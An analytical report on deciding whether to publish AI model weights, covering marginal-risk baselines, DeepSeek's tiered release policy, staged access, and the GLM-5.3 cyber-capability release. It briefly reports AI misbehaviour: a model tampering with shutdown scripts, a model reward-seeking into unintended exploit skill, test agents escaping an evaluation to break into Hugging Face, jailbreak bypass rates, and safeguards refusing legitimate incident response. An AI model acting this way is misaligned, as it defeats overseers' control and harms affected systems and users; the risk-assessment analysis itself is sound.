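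No test can cover every combination of change, setting and data, and nobody yet knows which attacks are redundant. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit measures how much a model's dangerous abilities increase when its safeguards are removed. It is one of two recent attempts to make such testing routine, neither of which covers the full range of attacks. A developer with a limited budget should probably start with the cheapest changes, because most people will try those, and spend the rest on one or two determined attempts by specialists.

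A weak test can be worse than none if it leads a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back. For example, a developer might fine-tune its model for 200 steps with one group of settings, see no return of the dangerous knowledge and report that the safeguard is durable, when the settings may have been poor. A multiple-choice test can mislead in either direction, because a model may guess well from the form of the answers without knowing the subject, or may have useful abilities that the test doesn't measure. If regulators or customers reward good scores on a weak test, developers have a reason to build superficial safeguards that pass it.

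Results also need a common measure. Steps, examples, tokens and computing power all describe the effort of an attack, but the ranking of two defences can depend on which one is used, and none of them includes the cost of finding data or hiring someone who can use it. A developer should report them all and convert the overall effort into money, time and skill, to compare with its profiles of likely misusers. The small criminal group in Zhang's example has at least $50,000 and up to a week. A safeguard that can be removed in a day for $70 would not stop it, but one that also requires $100,000 worth of expert-written data to remove might.

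A developer should judge a safeguard against the most capable actor who might share an altered copy of the model, since ordinary users can then download that copy. If the developer has no good evidence that the safeguard would survive that actor's efforts, it should estimate the remaining risk as if the safeguard were absent.

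## Weighing the added risk and setting conditions for release

The developer now has an estimate of what outsiders could do with the weights after removing the safeguards that won't last, but this isn't enough to decide whether to publish. If criminals can already download something just as useful, one more release may change little, and withholding it would deny everyone else its benefits. The developer must therefore determine how much risk its own model adds, weigh that against the benefits, and write down the conditions under which it will release the weights.

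### Marginal risk in six steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do. Zhang takes the term from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it. A developer could apply these steps to, for example, a gang that poses as people's relatives and asks for money.

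1. Identify the threat. The developer specifies who would misuse the model and how, which its threat model should already do.
2. Measure the existing risk. The developer finds out how many people lose money to such messages now, and how much, without help from open models.
3. List the existing defences. Email providers filter messages, banks question unusual payments, and some families ring back to check.
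4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The developer compares what the gang achieves with the new model and what it achieves with the tools it already has.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. If banks could prevent most of the extra losses by delaying first payments to new accounts, the increase matters less than if nobody had an answer to it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The comparison might assume, for example, that the gang can run the model cheaply and that email filters will not improve.

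Defences can change the assessment as much as the fourth step can, although people often treat that step as the whole method. A model that doubles the number of scam messages does little harm if filters catch nearly all of them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models. Two years later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

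### How the baseline changes the answer

The result of the fourth step depends on what the developer compares its model with. In this invented example, the gang sends 10,000 messages and would catch 70 victims by using the new model with its refusals removed.

| What the gang would use instead | Victims per 10,000 messages | Difference the new model makes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web search and copied templates | 20 | +50 |
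| The best existing open-weight model, with refusals removed | 60 | +10 |
| The best hosted model, with the refusals and account bans the gang would face | 35 | +35 |
| The best hosted model, if it never refused | 90 | −20 |

A developer that wants to publish its model could choose the last row and announce that the model is less dangerous than one already on the market. That would be true of the two models' abilities, but the gang can use the hosted model only with its safeguards. If the provider later repairs a filter, the 35 will fall but the 70 will not.

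When deciding whether to release a model, the developer should compare it with what the gang would otherwise use. In the example, that is the best open-weight model, so the release adds ten victims. OpenAI relied mainly on this comparison when it judged that gpt-oss added little risk in biology. Comparing the model with web search overstates what one release adds, because the difference includes the effect of every earlier model. But web search hardly changes from one release to the next, so it is a useful baseline for tracking how far the total risk has risen.

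Zhang warns that these comparisons require shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. Two honest developers may disagree about which open model is best at fraud or how often a hosted model refuses. It is reasonable to ask a developer to report all of these comparisons and say which one it based its decision on.

A baseline also goes out of date quickly. Tse and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts of a model whenever they make a material change to its training, tools or release method. They cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of why a comparison on release day is not enough. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can still get around the model's refusals.

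### Small increases that add up

If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, a series of individually acceptable releases can add up to too much added risk. For example, if each release raises the best open-weight score on a test of dangerous ability by 5 per cent, ten releases raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ − 1). If four developers each publish two such models a year, the score rises by 48 per cent in a year.

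A score doesn't measure the amount of harm, which may rise suddenly even when the score rises steadily. If the score starts at 40 and each release raises it by 5 per cent, eight releases bring it to 59 and the ninth brings it to 62. If an attack only becomes practical at 60, the ninth release makes it practical, yet its developer could truthfully report the same 5 per cent increase as the other eight.

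Tse and colleagues accept this objection and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. A simple way is to keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the best open-weight model on 1 January 2025, and limit the total increase since then. With a limit of 25 per cent, the fifth release in the example would fail because the total would be 28 per cent. But the fifth developer would then have to hold back a model hardly different from the four that its rivals had published.

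### If others will publish anyway

A developer asked to withhold its model's weights can reply that doing so achieves little if a rival soon publishes an equally capable model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a diverse group of Chinese developers whose open-weight models seemed to have caught up with or overtaken models from elsewhere. No single company, and probably no single country, can keep such models out of circulation for long.

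The reply is worth taking seriously, and a developer can put rough numbers on it. If a model would lead to 100 successful attacks a year, spread evenly, and a rival will certainly publish an equally capable model in three months, holding the model back prevents 25 attacks in the first year. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the rival will publish then, and otherwise nobody does so that year, holding back prevents an average of 55 attacks (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 100). A developer that relies on this reply should therefore say who it expects to publish, and when. The argument is much stronger for a company that trails the best open model than for one about to overtake it.

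The expectation that other developers will release their models can also be self-fulfilling. If five developers each publish because they expect the other four to, all five models come out, even if each would have preferred a pause. Developers can also come to expect more caution from each other. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release.

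Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered version would have beaten its open-weight rival DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but the released version scored below it. With DeepSeek's model as the baseline, this modest cut kept the release from raising the best open-weight score, though only on this one test and before anyone had modified the weights.

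### What openness is worth

Developers also have to weigh the benefits of a release. Tse and colleagues put these near the beginning of their framework and cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk.

Research is the most obvious beneficiary of releasing the weights. With them, outsiders can study how a model works inside, look for biases and flaws, check the developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. Poorer laboratories can build on a model they could not have afforded to train, but they cannot repeat the training unless the developer also publishes the training data and code.

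Privacy is a practical reason for many organisations to use released weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone. Running a model locally also lets a clinic with an unreliable internet connection keep using it. People can also adapt the weights to languages and specialist jobs that a large provider would not bother with.

The benefit for defence is more disputed. Security teams can inspect an open-weight model, fit it to their own systems and use it during an attack without depending on an outside provider. Zhang doubts that this will be enough. Defenders have to guard against every weakness because an attacker needs only one, and they cannot yet trust unreliable AI tools in the systems that most need protection. Zhang cites early polling of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.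 The balance probably differs between fields. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it, whereas producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

Finally, open release makes AI less dependent on a few companies and countries. It lets new firms compete, gives poorer regions access to advanced models, and allows more people to influence how AI develops. These benefits are smaller for the largest models, which need expensive hardware. If that cost limits misuse, as Tse and colleagues argue, it must limit other direct use in much the same way. Companies that host the models cheaply would widen access, increasing both the benefits and the opportunities for misuse.

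Assessors should measure the benefits of a release, like its risks, against what existing models already provide. If a hospital already has an open-weight model nearly as good, a new release gives it only the improvement. A developer that claims a small marginal risk because similar models exist can't also count the whole value of open models as the benefit of its release. Critics make the opposite mistake when they compare the total danger of open models with the small benefit of one more.

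A release's harms and benefits, such as cheaper fraud and better translation into Yoruba, have no common unit, so no formula will settle the comparison. The developer can at least record who would gain, whether they need the weights or could use another form of access, and what they would lose by waiting six months. Medical privacy, for example, is a strong reason to have good open-weight models but a weaker reason to publish the newest one this month.

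### DeepSeek's tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy that ties the release of weights to comparisons with other models. It starts from the position that openness is not itself a risk and that the company will keep publishing weights. The next day, the Chinese news site 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and described its contents from copies users had saved. The site reported no reason for the removal. The terms are still worth studying, but it is uncertain whether DeepSeek stands by all of them.

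ChinaTechNews reports that the policy requires one approval for a model's website and API and another for its downloadable weights, so a model approved for hosted use does not automatically qualify for open release.

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of DeepSeek's assessment process. Testers ask what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the protections available for that kind of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For a planned open release, they test again with the service safeguards switched off. The assessors then record how likely and how severe each harm is, what they are unsure of and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. DeepSeek therefore at least records how small increases in risk add up.

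The company compares each model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading hosted models. It uses the result to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis; strict protective measures, preferably ones that last after release; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
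| L3 | At least as strong as the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has declared unacceptable. The safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk left after safeguards. DeepSeek says it will not go ahead if the remaining risk is unacceptable. 刘 adds that the company would postpone the open release and adjust the model.

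DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's four areas of risk contain five kinds of red line. For each, the analysis covers where people would use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which model abilities would make it possible.

### One model with four results

DeepSeek assigns a tier in each area separately, regardless of the model's overall ranking (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The table uses an invented model to show why this matters. A higher score means more dangerous ability, and the best reference model may differ from row to row.

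| Area | Best open-weight model | Best hosted model | Invented model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 68 | 85 | 72 | L2: publishable if it meets the extra conditions |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 70 | 41 | L1: publishable after the ordinary assessment |
| Manipulation | 58 | 64 | 66 | L3: the analysis finds a wide safety margin, so publishable with approval |
| Loss of control | 40 | 50 | 52 | L3: the assessors cannot show a margin, so not publishable |

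The model averages 58, compared with 55 for the best open-weight scores and 67 for the best hosted ones. Judged by its average, it would be an ordinary L2 model, and nobody would notice that it beats the leading hosted models in two areas. Because the developer cannot publish the weights for some purposes and withhold them for others, the failure in the last row rules out an open release.

DeepSeek could still approve the model for its website. It could also try to train out the troublesome behaviour, but before publishing the weights it would need evidence that the change lasts.

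The manipulation row shows that L3 does not always mean great danger. If the leading hosted models are poor at manipulation, a model can beat them and still be far from a red line. The tier determines only how much proof DeepSeek requires.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI sorts models by the risk that remains, whatever other developers have released.

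| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that people have modified maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Restrict or stage the release |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and assess the model again |

If a model moves into the red zone after its weights are released, the developer can no longer suspend it and has to rely on the wider community to respond.

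DeepSeek's tiers and the zones can rate the same model differently. If the best open-weight model has already crossed a red line in biology, a slightly weaker new model is L1 under DeepSeek's comparison, although it may belong in the red zone. The schemes also differ on intermediate cases. Tse and colleagues want a yellow-zone model released in stages or under restrictions, while DeepSeek has to consider a staged release for an L2 model but may still publish the weights at once.

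Tse and colleagues place these decisions in a wider comparison between exposure and resilience. Exposure is the risk society faces, which depends on the setting in which people use the model, the people or faults that could cause harm, and the model's abilities. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand the harm, through measures such as secure software, public education and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another. This approach is reasonable, though it requires a developer to judge the readiness of every country where somebody might download the weights. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's red-line analysis covers the three exposure factors but not resilience.

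#### Why the threshold should be lower

According to Tse and colleagues, an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. A provider can assess a hosted model with its filters, monitoring and account bans in place. Once the weights are public, careless amateurs and well-funded criminals can get the model on the same day, use it where the developer can't see, and alter it.

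If a model would enable 100 serious crimes a year without service safeguards, and those safeguards would prevent 90 of them, a developer willing to tolerate ten a year could host the model. The same developer could release the weights only of a model that would enable no more than ten a year without those safeguards.

How much lower the threshold should be depends on what the developer has measured. Tse and colleagues compare models as released, with their refusals in place. If the developer has already tested a version without refusals and with specialised training, the score includes most of what an attacker gains by modifying the weights, and lowering the threshold for that reason would count the same danger twice. Some extra caution still makes sense because better tools will appear after the release and the developer can't take the model back.

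The framework gives no figure for the reduction. It acknowledges that the contrast with hosted models is not always sharp, since customers can sometimes override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the provider's API. It also says that thresholds for open models might rise over time if the people who use them become good at finding and fixing dangers.

#### An American comparison

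For a US comparison, Meta proposed in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 to release a model only if the remaining risk was "moderate", meaning that the model would not significantly help anyone carry out one of the catastrophic attacks Meta had listed in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. A model that would help significantly, but not make such an attack possible, was "high" risk, and Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model. Zhang cites a newer Meta policy from 2026, so the 2025 rules may not reflect what Meta would do now, but they show one way to write release conditions.

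The word "uniquely" makes Meta's highest risk level depend on marginal risk. If criminals could carry out the same attack with another company's model, Meta's would no longer be the unique cause. The assessment can therefore change when a rival releases something, a weakness Meta's rule shares with DeepSeek's tiers.

### Reference models that keep moving

The invented model failed the loss-of-control area with a score of 52. If a rival then published an open-weight model that scored 60, the invented model would drop from L3 to L1 without any change to its weights. DeepSeek would no longer need a documented safety margin or the committee's approval in that area. The model's marginal risk would be smaller, because a worse model would already be public. But the policy would require less proof even though the danger of having many such models in circulation had grown.

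DeepSeek's own releases can even change the reference. If a DeepSeek model is the strongest open-weight model in some area, the company's next model only needs to be slightly weaker there to count as L1.

A model can also be placed in a low tier despite a worrying result. Concordia AI rated the dangerous abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would probably make it L1 in all of them, but the same model tampered with shutdown scripts. DeepSeek's testers assess a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, and they might act on such a finding in the ordinary assessment, but the L1 tier would not require them to analyse it against a red line.

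The simplest fix is to do a red-line analysis for every model and use the tiers only to decide how thorough that analysis should be. A developer could also freeze the references for a year at a time, but it would then sometimes withhold a model no more dangerous than one already available. If its rivals used moving references, it would bear the commercial cost alone.

### Judgement in place of numbers

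ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing its full analyses of safety margins for the most capable models. 程 likewise says that the whole industry has yet to solve the problem of measuring the margin.

Developers have decent reasons to avoid a fixed score. Tests become outdated, a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a particular test, and no score captures every way a model might be dangerous. But without a limit set in advance, a developer can end up calling whatever margin the finished model has "sufficient". METR had the same difficulty with OpenAI, which did not disclose what result would have stopped it from releasing gpt-oss.

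A developer can combine judgement with numbers by deciding beforehand what the margin has to cover. Suppose experts set a red line at 80 on some test, and the most dangerous version of the model that the developer could make scores 62, which is 18 points below the line. If the test may be wrong by 5 points and better tools are likely to add 8 within a year, the model could reach 75, leaving a margin of 5. If the error is 10 points and the improvement is also 10, the model could reach 82, leaving no margin. These figures are debatable, and outsiders can challenge them only if the developer writes them down.

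The L3 condition is also hard to meet honestly, because it calls for evidence of safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model and can change its safeguards. A developer releasing the weights of a similarly capable model would have the same doubt but could not change the safeguards on copies already released. If DeepSeek applies its rule strictly, it may find that few L3 models in biology or hacking qualify.

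### Developers that approve their own releases

DeepSeek's own AI ethics committee approves L2 and L3 releases. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* notes that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but the policy does not give them a permanent place.

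People who built a model know it best, and a decision by a committee that includes lawyers and safety staff is better than one by the product team alone. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has also promised to keep the teams that test a model organisationally independent of those that manage its release. But every permanent member of the committee works for a company that gains from releasing the model on time. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce commitments they wrote for themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 观察者网 asks how much of their reasoning companies will make public.

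DeepSeek's policy calls for a public model card with each release. The card should state that the company has assessed the model under the policy, list the areas covered, summarize the results, and give the reasons for release. Outsiders could then check whether the reasons fit the results, but they would not learn from the card about models the company decided not to publish or objections the committee overruled.

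DeepSeek also commissioned tests from an outside organisation, Concordia AI, before it published the policy. That was a good precedent, but Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek now uses, and one organisation is unlikely to be the harshest critic of both the standard and its application. For an L3 release, DeepSeek could ask a second organisation to review the safety margin, give it full access to the weights, and agree before the tests begin that the reviewer may publish any disagreement.

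## Choosing who gets access, and when

A developer that cannot yet justify publishing a model's weights can still let people use the model in other ways, and it can publish the weights later. Nobody can undo that publication, so Tse and colleagues think it is often more useful to ask which form of access to offer than whether to release the model at all.

### What each form of access allows

The table lists five forms of access, roughly in order of how much users can do.

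| Form of access | What users can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Send requests and read the answers; sometimes fine-tune the model through the provider | The weights, the filters, records of use and the power to close accounts |
| Deeper access for vetted researchers | Use a version with fewer refusals, or see some of the model's internal activity, through a special connection | The weights and the power to end the arrangement |
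| Research sandbox | Run their own experiments on the weights inside a closed system and take away only the results | The weights and a record of each experiment |
| Gated download | Run, study, change and copy the model on their own machines | A list of recipients and the right to sue them |
| Full publication | The same, without applying | Licence terms that it can seldom enforce |

A developer can withdraw hosted, researcher or sandbox access on the day it discovers a problem, but it can't recall weights shared through a gated download. If there are many recipients, it should expect a leak.

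In a staged release, the developer moves from one form of access to another, or releases successively stronger models, and decides before each step whether to go ahead. If the steps happen on fixed dates whatever happens, the developer has only delayed publication.

A sandbox protects the weights well but makes researchers dependent on the developer they are studying. The developer pays for the computing, sees the experiments and decides who gets access, so it could shut out a critic or learn of an embarrassing result before anyone else. A written right to publish helps protect researchers' independence. The developer also has to limit what leaves the sandbox, since a researcher who can take out unlimited data could take out the weights.

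### Which research needs the weights

Tse and colleagues point out that some research into how a model works, or how to make it behave as people intend, requires more than an API. But researchers can often work on the weights without having their own copy.

| Question | Least access that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model give false or biased answers? | Hosted access |
| What can it do when it does not refuse? | Deeper access, to a version with fewer refusals |
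| How does it arrive at an answer? | A sandbox that shows its internal activity |
| Do its safeguards survive fine-tuning, merging or compression? | A sandbox in which testers can change the weights freely |
| Does it work on a hospital's own machines, with records that may not leave the building? | A copy of the weights |
| Can another team repeat the study in ten years? | A copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw |

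The last row matters more than it may seem, because providers update and retire hosted models, and no one can check a study of a retired model. A developer could preserve the evidence by depositing a copy of the model with a trusted archive, without giving the weights to every researcher who wants to repeat the work.

A developer can ask each applicant what experiment they plan and offer the least access that would allow it. Meta gave the LLaMA weights to every researcher it approved, including those who only wanted to study the model's answers. Asking for a plan takes staff time and favours applicants who already know what they are looking for. Some of the best uses of open models have come from programmers who were just trying things out and could not have described those uses in an application.

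### GPT-2, released in four sizes

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was an early example of staged release. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the 1.5 billion version in November.

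Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI watched for misuse and worked with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. The last step doubled the model's size but raised the score by less than a third as much as the step before, which was a good reason to think that publishing the full version would change little.

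Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company didn't consider it accurate enough to rely on alone. Still, by November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

Because each stage was a different model, OpenAI could observe how the public used a weaker version while keeping the stronger one on its own machines. This approach works when abilities grow smoothly with size, but it would give little warning of an ability that appeared only in the largest version.

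OpenAI did not fully control the schedule for releasing GPT-2. In August, more than two months before OpenAI published the full-size model, two recent Brown University graduates published their own reconstruction of it, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone determined to misuse a model of that size no longer had to wait for OpenAI. The fact that little harm followed is also weak evidence that staging the release helped, since GPT-2 wrote rather poor text by later standards and might have done no more harm if OpenAI had published everything in February.

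### Claude Mythos Preview, released to defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic staged access differently, by giving its strongest model to a small group of users. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, withheld it from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it for defence. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from beginning to end by itself. (An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to attack a system.) The study, published through Anthropic, reports that Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before malicious users had a comparable model.

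How long such a head start lasts depends on other developers. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 ended Glasswing's head start. Z.AI announced that model 129 days after Mythos Preview, which is near the short end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

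The figure of 10,000 is Anthropic's own count of flaws found. A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Chmura expected attacks on known but unfixed flaws to increase in the months after the announcement. The share of serious flaws fixed before a comparable model became public would be a better measure of what Glasswing achieved.

Limited release also leaves most defenders out. A small hospital or a volunteer programmer could benefit when a Glasswing member repaired software they used, but could not use the model to look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic decided who got access. The restriction also failed to prevent unauthorised use on launch day.

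### Z.AI's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights on safety grounds before. Concordia AI wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI.

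Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in simulated environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that its skill at building exploits grew more than the designers had intended, because the model pursued whatever rewards were available. Z.AI also writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

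The card gives these results from hacking tests:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in source code | 84.5% | 77.2% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards working exploits | 54.4% | 24.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: exploit tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 247 | 293 |

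News reports made much of GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym. Z.AI ran the model once on each of 1,507 tasks, so the lead over Fable 5 amounts to about 11 tasks, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The gap in building exploits is much larger and runs the other way. (eWeek gives the same Anthropic scores under the name Mythos 5.)

All the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from additional training, since both models have the same base. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so although repeating Z.AI's training would have been hard, a well-funded group could have tried to train the same skills into that model during the delay.

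Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted partners evaluated the model first. Broader access and the API came next, and Z.AI published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and preparations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed prices for the API while the weights were still to come. It also reports that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which had already become popular under the name Ox Alpha. A developer that delays a model because of a dangerous skill should test smaller models in the same family for that skill before releasing them.

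GLM-5.3's weights were public by early September. Hugging Face's page for the model then showed 410,074 downloads over the previous month, along with 37 compressed versions and 3 fine-tuned ones. Some of those downloads will have been repeats, and few people own machines that can run a model with 753 billion weights, but there were still far more downloads than Z.AI could have traced. eWeek had reported that the company would keep sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, but that restriction could apply only to the hosted service. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were out.

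### What testers found afterwards

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Fasano and colleagues followed on 29 September with the finding that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Abdullahi (2026) reported this under the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. That ranking is compatible with Z.AI's scores, in which GLM-5.3 trails well behind a newer Anthropic model. An open-weight model had come close to one that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April, while Anthropic had moved further ahead.

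The sharper criticism was of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Even at the lowest rate, the safeguards offer little protection against someone who can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would succeed at least once about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.36³).

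The comparison with Claude fairly describes what each company offered users, but it is less useful for judging the decision to publish weights. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in these tests, Z.AI would still have needed to show that the refusals survived fine-tuning. The failure rate does show how little skill a misuser needed. Many people can copy a simple technique, but retraining a model of this size takes a team with expensive hardware.

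Other testers confirmed the hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That is close to the improvement Z.AI had reported.

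### The dispute over the release

Anthropic competes with Z.AI, sells hosted models, and gains if customers and lawmakers come to distrust free ones. CAISI, Irregular and the Japanese institute support its finding about ability, so readers need not rely on Anthropic for that. The bypass rates are Anthropic's own measurements and deserve more caution until someone else repeats them, which others can do because the weights are public.

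OpenAI is also a competitor. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after Z.AI's announcement that open-weight models with close to the best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Weeks earlier, OpenAI's test agents had escaped from a hacking evaluation and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

In the announcement, Z.AI argued that if attackers have powerful tools, defenders need open ones too. It reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, over a thousand of them critical or serious, and it offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. The discoveries and the scans are considerable benefits, but Z.AI could provide both while keeping the weights on its own computers. They are a reason to give defenders access to the model, but little reason to give everyone a copy.

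The breach at Hugging Face is a better argument for open weights. Axios reports that safeguards on leading US models blocked the company's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Incident responders have to examine malicious code, and a filter may not be able to tell that work from an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register for their most capable hacking models, which should prevent some of these refusals. But registration won't help much if a company hasn't applied before it discovers a break-in, and some victims will not want to send evidence of a breach to an outside provider. They can start work immediately with an open-weight model on their own machines.

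This argument is also about power. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said the clearest argument for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Under registration schemes, for example, a few companies decide whose security work deserves the best tools. Huang also has a commercial interest in open models, because people who run them need chips.

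A Lawfare commentary published before GLM-5.3 appeared called keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and urged governments to concentrate on tightening security. This view may well be right over several years, but it is premature over several months, because AISI's measured gap suggests that a leading developer can give defenders a useful amount of time.

#### Has the release done harm?

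*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may not justify the level of alarm. It cites a July evaluation by the US and UK institutes in which another open model, Kimi K3, did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests, against 32.2 for K3, so K3's failures are poor evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do.

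*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) gives a candid account from a supporter of open models. More than a month after the weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April, with more incidents but no collapse. Then, in late October, a wave of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, which people called Black October. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not be the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works.

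Lambert also describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site, but the experiment shows that people outside government and the large laboratories could use the weights to find a serious way into other people's computers.

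It is still unclear how much harm GLM-5.3 has caused. Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, and many of those searching had closed models at least as good as GLM-5.3. Investigators would usually need the attacker's machine or its records to attribute an attack to GLM-5.3. The problems reported in October are therefore weak evidence against the release, just as two months without such reports would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

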